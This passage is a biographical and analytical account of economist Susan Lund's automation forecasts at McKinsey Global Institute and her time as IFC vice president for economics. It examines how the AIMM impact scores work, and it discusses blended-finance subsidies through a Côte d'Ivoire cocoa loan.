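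*The future of work in America* (2019), with Lund as first author, applied the model to more than 3,000 counties. It projected that 25 large or fast-growing cities and their surroundings could account for about 60% of US job growth to 2030, while many rural counties might have a decade of flat or falling employment. In the midpoint scenario, automation would displace 25.5% of Hispanic workers and 22.4% of white workers. These differences come from the jobs that people in each place and group already held. The model does not include data on whether a particular employer will buy the machines or whether a laid-off worker will move to another state.

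Lund also led *The future of work after COVID-19* (2021), which covered eight countries and grouped occupations by how much physical contact they involved. The researchers expected remote work, online shopping and faster automation to outlast the pandemic. They estimated that more than 100 million workers, or one in 16, might have to change occupation by 2030. For rich countries, the estimate was up to 25% higher than MGI's earlier one. The same figure appears in the introduction to *The workforce of the future*, a McKinsey podcast interview with Lund and Smit.

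The biggest change was in the outlook for low-wage jobs. The earlier reports projected that low-wage work would grow while middle-wage work shrank. Lund now said that the pandemic might also reduce low-wage jobs, which had been a safety net for displaced workers. According to People Matters' *MGI explores the lasting impact of COVID fueled disruptions*, she advised displaced workers to prepare for better-paid and more complex jobs in fields such as health care, technology, teaching and human resources.

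### Lund's views on policy

Lund set out her recommendations most fully in a 2017 commentary with Tyson. They called fears of mass technological unemployment misplaced, but they expected a painful transition and thought income inequality would probably keep growing. Their first recommendation was to keep total demand high through fiscal and monetary policy, including investment in infrastructure, housing and care. This follows from the model, since retraining a clerk as a care worker helps only if employers are hiring care workers.

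Tyson and Lund's second proposal was a large expansion of training. Government spending on training and job-search help had fallen in most OECD countries over two decades, and American companies had cut back too. Tyson and Lund argued that workers with children and mortgages needed courses lasting weeks or months, with financial support, and could not be expected to pay for two-year degrees. They liked German apprenticeships, which pay people while they learn, and Sweden's job-security councils, which employers fund and which give laid-off workers income, coaching and training. They also wanted health care, child care and pensions to follow workers from job to job. They cited AT&T as an example of good company training, and the article disclosed that one of them sat on the company's board.

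The evidence on training is mixed. In a large randomised trial of the main American federal programmes, personal help from job counsellors raised earnings, but funding for training added little within 30 months. Programmes that screen applicants and train them for specific jobs with local employers did much better in trials reviewed by Katz and colleagues (2022). This evidence supports the employer partnerships that Tyson and Lund recommended more than it supports short courses in general, but screening excludes many of the people who most need help.

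In *America's Uneven Future of Work*, Tyson and Lund (2019) returned to automation and who was most vulnerable to it. Tyson later became more pessimistic about job quality. Writing with the political scientist John Zysman for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, she still expected rich countries to have roughly enough jobs, but doubted that AI and automation would support enough good ones. Lund's own writing on AI deals with work and wages, and she appears to have made no public statement on AI safety or catastrophic risk.

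### The forecasts so far

Most of these forecasts are for 2030, so only parts of them can be tested so far. Remote work has lasted, as the 2021 report expected. Barrero, Bloom and Davis estimate from surveys that it accounts for roughly a quarter of paid workdays in the United States, several times the level before the pandemic. The evidence so far goes against the warning about low-wage jobs. Employment in American restaurants and bars had returned to its pre-pandemic level by autumn 2023, and Autor, Dube and McGrew (2023) found that pay had risen fastest for the lowest-paid workers, reversing about a third of the growth in wage inequality since 1980.

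The forecasts by place are harder to judge. New York, Los Angeles and San Francisco lost residents early in the pandemic and many rural areas gained them, but Dallas, Austin and Phoenix kept growing quickly, as Lund's team had expected. Health care has supplied a large share of new American jobs, as the team also predicted. The team had expected production work to decline, but factory employment was about the same in 2025 as in 2017.

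The forecast of which skills would be safe from automation has aged worst. In 2017 MGI's researchers thought technology might understand language as well as a typical person by 2027 at the earliest. MGI's *The economic potential of generative AI* (2023) moved that date to 2023 and raised its estimate of how much working time could technically be automated from about half to between 60% and 70%. The increase was largest for educated workers, whereas Tyson and Lund had expected jobs requiring a degree to grow and those requiring only a high school education to shrink. AI systems now write software, draft legal documents and carry out long office tasks with little supervision. Technology and human resources, two of the fields Lund recommended in 2021, are among the more exposed.

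MGI's *Agents, robots, and us* (2025), published after Lund had left, estimates that existing technology could in theory automate 57% of American working hours, compared with 46% in the 2017 work. Employment has changed much less. American unemployment stayed below 5% throughout 2025, and in October the Yale Budget Lab found that the mix of occupations was not changing much faster than in earlier periods of new technology. The clearest sign of trouble is among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records to show that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work since late 2022. Software developers of that age were among the hardest hit, which fits poorly with the forecast of a 55% rise in the use of technological skills. Higher interest rates and a hiring slump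 in the technology industry may explain some of the fall.

*Generative AI and the future of work in America*, a 2023 MGI report, counted 8.6 million occupational shifts in the United States from 2019 to 2022 and projected another 12 million by 2030. The total of about 21 million is near the bottom of the range of 16 million to 54 million that *Jobs lost, jobs gained* had given for the country. The comparison is rough because the pandemic caused many of the early shifts. There is no equivalent count for the world, and no statistical office records how many people automation has displaced, so the global figure of 400 million may be impossible to check even in 2030.

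The expected gap between rich and poor countries still looks right, although the reason has partly changed. In the 2017 model, low wages delayed automation in India because machines cost more than workers. Language models are cheap to use almost anywhere, but fewer people in poor countries do the kind of office work that these models do well. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2025 that 34% of jobs in high-income countries had some exposure to generative AI, compared with 11% in low-income countries.

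## Vice president at the International Finance Corporation, 2022 to 2025

IFC's member governments expect its loans and share purchases both to earn a return and to promote development. When Philippe Le Houérou became its chief executive in March 2016, the board thought IFC was neglecting development. According to Edwards (2020), in *'A complete mental shift'*, the board was unhappy that IFC was drifting towards commercial deals that added little to what private investors already did, and that its investment in the poorest countries had stagnated. One of Le Houérou's first decisions was to "put economists back into IFC". He hired more of them and gave them an independent vice presidency, which Lund later ran.

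The new department's first big task was to find a way to compare investments by their expected benefits. IFC's existing system assessed impact only three years after a project began, according to Bretton Woods Project's *AIMM* (2018), which was too late to influence the decision to invest. In October 2017 Hans Peter Lankes, the new vice president for economics, presented the replacement, Anticipated Impact Measurement and Monitoring (AIMM), as the news site Devex reported in *IFC's new way to measure development impact*.

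Lund took over the post sometime between May 2021 and 30 June 2022, when IFC (2022) listed her among its managers. Her economists forecast economic conditions, assessed country risk and wrote country private sector diagnostics, which are studies of what holds back private investment in a country. According to her 2022 Milken Institute profile, she was also responsible for AIMM, for research, and for finding uses for blended concessional finance, which combines donor money on below-market terms with commercial finance.

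The job changed over time. Saldinger (2021) reported in *IFC tweaks organizational structure* that in March 2021, IFC's managers gave the economics vice president control of corporate strategy and put partnerships under someone else. IFC's later biography, *Susan M. Lund*, lists partnerships with governments, charities and foundations among her duties but does not mention corporate strategy.

### How AIMM scores an investment

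Since January 2018, IFC has scored every new investment before deciding on it, and by April 2026 it had scored more than 2,900, according to its *Anticipated Impact Measurement and Monitoring*. Lund inherited the system, and IFC has changed some details since she left. The *AIMM Guidance Note* (2026) describes the current method.

IFC's economists first choose the project's most important expected outcome, such as more loans for small businesses. They do not add up every benefit. They then rate the size of the problem in that country, called the gap, and how much the project would do about it compared with similar projects of similar cost, called the intensity. Benchmarks for each of 29 sectors guide these judgments, which combine as follows:

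| Intensity | Small gap | Medium gap | Large gap | Very large gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below average | Marginal | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Average | Moderate | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Above average | Moderate | Strong | Strong | Very strong |
| Significantly above average | Strong | Strong | Very strong | Very strong |

For a second rating, the economists assess whether the project will lead other companies to make the wider market more competitive, resilient or sustainable. They consider how developed the market is, how innovative the project is, and how easily the innovation could spread. A new kind of service that rivals can copy scores well in a country where the industry barely exists, while expanding a standard business in a well-developed market scores badly.

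Each of the two ratings earns 50 points if it is very strong, 30 if strong, 12 if moderate and 4 if marginal. If serious risks, such as an inexperienced owner or unpredictable regulation, threaten an outcome, the economists multiply its points by 0.75. In earlier versions of AIMM, they called this step the likelihood adjustment. They round each result to an even number, add the two, and give 10 extra points to projects that contribute substantially to climate goals or inclusion. A total of 72 or more is "excellent", 43 to 71 is "good", 22 to 42 is "satisfactory", and anything lower is "low".

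The discount for risk is mild and never reverses the order of two ratings, however large the risk. A very strong outcome with serious risks gets 38 points, compared with 30 for a strong outcome without them. If the risky project had an even chance of achieving nothing, its expected value would be 25 points, and the safe one would be the better choice. IFC has a reason to keep the discount small, because its shareholders want it to invest more in poor and conflict-affected countries, and a heavier discount would push it back towards safer ones.

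Le Houérou's managers told investment officers that the score was as important as a deal's economic rate of return, according to Edwards. But IFC weighs it against financial return, risk, the volume of investment and other priorities, so a high score does not guarantee approval. The score can also affect how a deal is designed, because a loan to a bank may earn more points if the money is reserved for small businesses than if the bank can use it freely.

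IFC's *Measuring Up* (2022) reports that 72% of the projects IFC committed money to in the year to June 2022 were rated good or excellent, down from 84% a year earlier. The high share could mean that AIMM had already screened out weak projects, or that most proposals score well. Comparing these ratings with those of rejected projects would help show which is true.

The score also measures the project's impact, which may differ from the impact of IFC's money. The economists compare the project with what would happen without it, even if another lender would have financed it. If a commercial bank was ready to finance a cement plant, IFC's loan changes little, but the plant gets the same score. IFC separately checks for what it calls additionality, meaning that it offers something private investors do not, and will not invest without it. Keeping the two questions apart is sensible, but it means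 that high scores across a portfolio do not show how much good IFC has done.

### A cocoa loan in Côte d'Ivoire

Sucden, a French commodity trader, buys cocoa beans in Côte d'Ivoire for export. In October 2023 IFC signed a loan of up to €100 million, renewable each year for up to four years, to finance this trade, according to IFC's *Sucden CDI* (2023). IFC expected the loan to benefit smallholder farmers (the project half of AIMM) and make the cocoa market more competitive (the market half).

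IFC keeps the scores of such deals confidential, so this example is hypothetical. If its economists judged that farmers' low incomes were a large gap and that the loan would do more about them than similar projects, the project outcome would be strong, for 30 points. Suppose they also judged that the cocoa market was moderately developed and that rivals could easily copy Sucden's methods. If they considered those methods moderately innovative, the market outcome would be strong too, and without serious risks the total would be 60, or good. If they considered the methods only slightly innovative, the market outcome would be moderate and the total would be 42, or satisfactory, which is one band lower.

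That judgment would be difficult here. Sucden's *IFC, FMO and OPEC Fund come together*, which announces a later loan, lists traceable cocoa that meets EU deforestation rules among the benefits. But those rules give every exporter to Europe a reason to trace its beans, so rivals might have done so without Sucden's example.

### Subsidizing private companies

The 2023 loan was also a blended deal, with donor money expected from the Global Agriculture and Food Security Program and the private sector window of the International Development Association (IDA). IDA is the part of the World Bank that gives grants and cheap loans to the poorest countries. According to Flammer, Giroux and Heal (2026), in *Blended finance*, IFC provided €40 million at a below-market interest rate and other lenders provided €60 million at market rates. IFC justified this help by saying that the project was too risky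 and its expected return too low to go ahead without it.

IFC measures the subsidy as the difference between a reference price, such as the market interest rate, and what the borrower pays. If the market rate were 9% and Sucden paid 6% on the €40 million, the subsidy would be €1.2 million a year, or 1.2% of the €100 million. The real rates may have been quite different. Flammer and colleagues found that the subsidy averaged 5.15% of the project's cost across 173 of IFC's blended deals from 2018 to 2023.

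A 5% subsidy is good value if it makes a useful project possible, but if the project would have happened anyway, the money just benefits the company's owners. Charles Kenny of the Center for Global Development, a think tank, told Edwards that the IDA window was "sucking up aid money" for private firms whose projects had limited impact. The window began in 2017 with $2.5 billion, which IDA could otherwise have given or lent to governments for things like schools and clinics.

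A company knows better than IFC whether it needs a subsidy, and has every reason to say that it does. In *A Rule for Private Sector Subsidies*, González (2026) proposes to base such subsidies on additionality and competitive allocation. If several companies had to bid for a subsidy, each would have a reason to ask for no more than it needed. But in the poorest countries, where IFC uses many of its subsidies, there may be only one company able to carry out the project.

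Sucden's next loan is weak evidence that the subsidy was temporary. In late 2024 IFC arranged up to €250 million for the same trade, according to IFC's *Sucden II* (2024), and the project description does not mention donor support. The first loan may have shown lenders that the business was safe, as blended finance is meant to do, or Sucden may never have needed a subsidy. The second loan does not show that private lenders had gained confidence, because all the money came from development institutions: €120 million from IFC, €80 million from the Dutch development bank FMO and €50 million from the OPEC Fund. Cocoa prices had also more than doubled since the first loan, so the extra money may not have bought much more cocoa.

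Flammer and colleagues also tested whether IFC gives larger subsidies to projects with greater expected benefits. Because they could not see the AIMM scores, they used a language model to reconstruct them from IFC's project descriptions, then divided each score by the project's cost. Projects one standard deviation higher on this measure received subsidies larger by 2.0 to 2.6 percentage points of project cost.

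This result is weak evidence that IFC rewards impact. The reconstructed scores hardly varied (average 6.24 out of 10, standard deviation 0.59), while project costs varied widely (average $108 million, standard deviation $214 million). Most of the variation in score per dollar must therefore come from cost, so the finding may largely mean that smaller projects get proportionally larger subsidies. That could be good policy, since small projects in risky countries often struggle to raise money.

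The researchers warned that IFC's analysts may have an incentive to exaggerate a project's benefits to justify a larger subsidy. They checked the wording of project descriptions for signs of this and found that projects described more positively did not tend to receive larger subsidies. This is only modestly reassuring, because an analyst can overstate a forecast in neutral language. The researchers could not compare forecasts with results because the projects were still under way.

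IFC has responded to complaints about subsidies mainly by disclosing them. Since 2019 it has published the size of the subsidy for each proposed project, with a justification, and it says it is the only development finance institution to do so. Outsiders can therefore see what a project costs donors, but they cannot easily compare that cost with the benefits IFC expects while AIMM scores stay confidential.

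### Whether the expected benefits arrived

The Independent Evaluation Group evaluates the World Bank Group's work and is separate from its management. Its *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2023* (2023) found that the success rate of IFC investments fell to 50% for those evaluated from 2020 to 2022. About three quarters of the projects aimed to change their markets as well as produce direct benefits. Projects achieved relatively few of the intended outcomes and often lacked suitable indicators of results.

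The group normally evaluates investments several years after approval, so most of those behind the 50% figure dated from before AIMM. The pandemic also disrupted many of them. The figure is therefore not a good measure of Lund's work or of AIMM, but it is a reason to doubt that cutting a risky project's points by a quarter is enough.

The lack of indicators is a more direct problem for AIMM, which depends on comparing forecasts with results. IFC now links every outcome it claims to at least one indicator and collects data from its clients each year. In its *Concept Note RAP 2025*, the Independent Evaluation Group planned to check how well IFC was identifying and tracking these indicators.

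Effects on markets will take longest to check. IFC assesses them only once, usually at the end of the fifth year, so most investments from Lund's time will not have a final score until 2027 or later. Even then, it will be hard to tell whether rivals copied a project or were already making similar changes. In a working paper with IFC and other development investors, IDB Invest, which finances companies in Latin America and the Caribbean, called for a common way to define, claim and measure these effects.

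According to the Bretton Woods Project, some civil society groups had a different objection and wanted IFC to build human rights into AIMM. IFC handles possible harm through separate environmental and social standards, and even the lowest AIMM rating earns points. A project that helps many customers but displaces a village could therefore get a high score, leaving the separate standards to protect the village.

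### Lund's public role and departure

Lund put her name to few public arguments during her years at IFC, and it is hard to tell whether running these programmes changed her views on jobs, trade or technology. News coverage was mostly about her official duties. For her three-day visit to Nepal in July 2023, The Kathmandu Post's *IFC Vice President Susan M Lund arrives in Nepal* reported that she would meet officials and business leaders to discuss investment, but did not quote her.

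IFC's research on artificial intelligence would have been similar to her earlier work on automation, but there is no good reason to credit her with its best-known survey. In June 2025 IFC surveyed more than 2,200 companies in over 85 countries, and the World Bank Group's *How AI travels* reported the results without naming her. About 40% of the companies used AI in some form, including 64% of digital businesses and 16% of others. The companies were backed by private equity or venture capital funds in IFC's portfolio, so ordinary businesses in these countries probably use AI less.

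She may already have left by then. IFC (2024) still listed her in that year's annual report, but IFC's *Organizational Structure* (2025) shows her post as vacant on 16 September 2025. IFC does not appear to have announced when or why she left, and there is no reliable public information about what she has done since. Several web pages, including her official IFC biography, still listed her title after she had left.

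When IFC drew up that chart, the vice presidency still had three departments, for economic and market research, impact measurement, and partnerships and blended finance. IFC then divided up the vice presidency's work, and its 2026 list of leaders has no vice president for economics. The chief financial officer now oversees blended finance, according to IFC's *John Gandolfo*, and so is responsible for both donor subsidies and efforts to raise private capital. The department that runs AIMM reports to the vice president for strategy and operations support, according to a 2026 job description, IFC's *Associate Economist / Economist*.

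Some of the economic research moved out of IFC. The World Bank advertised for a principal economic adviser for IFC and its sister agency for investment guarantees in *Director, Private Market and Deputy Chief Economist (IFC/MIGA)*, a notice that closed in January 2026. The adviser would report primarily to the World Bank Group's chief economist and secondarily to IFC's managing director. At least one former IFC economist now works on country private sector diagnostics at the World Bank, according to the bank's *Thea Louise Jung*.

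This partly reverses Le Houérou's reform. Sharing research across the World Bank Group should reduce duplication, and economists outside IFC may find it easier to criticize its plans. But the staff who score investments no longer have a vice president whose main job is economics, which could make it harder to resist pressure to approve deals. In *The World Bank Cannot Stop Reorganizing Its Private Sector Work*, González (2026) argues that repeated reorganizations have obscured a more basic problem, the World Bank's lack of a consistent way to decide when helping private business is justified.
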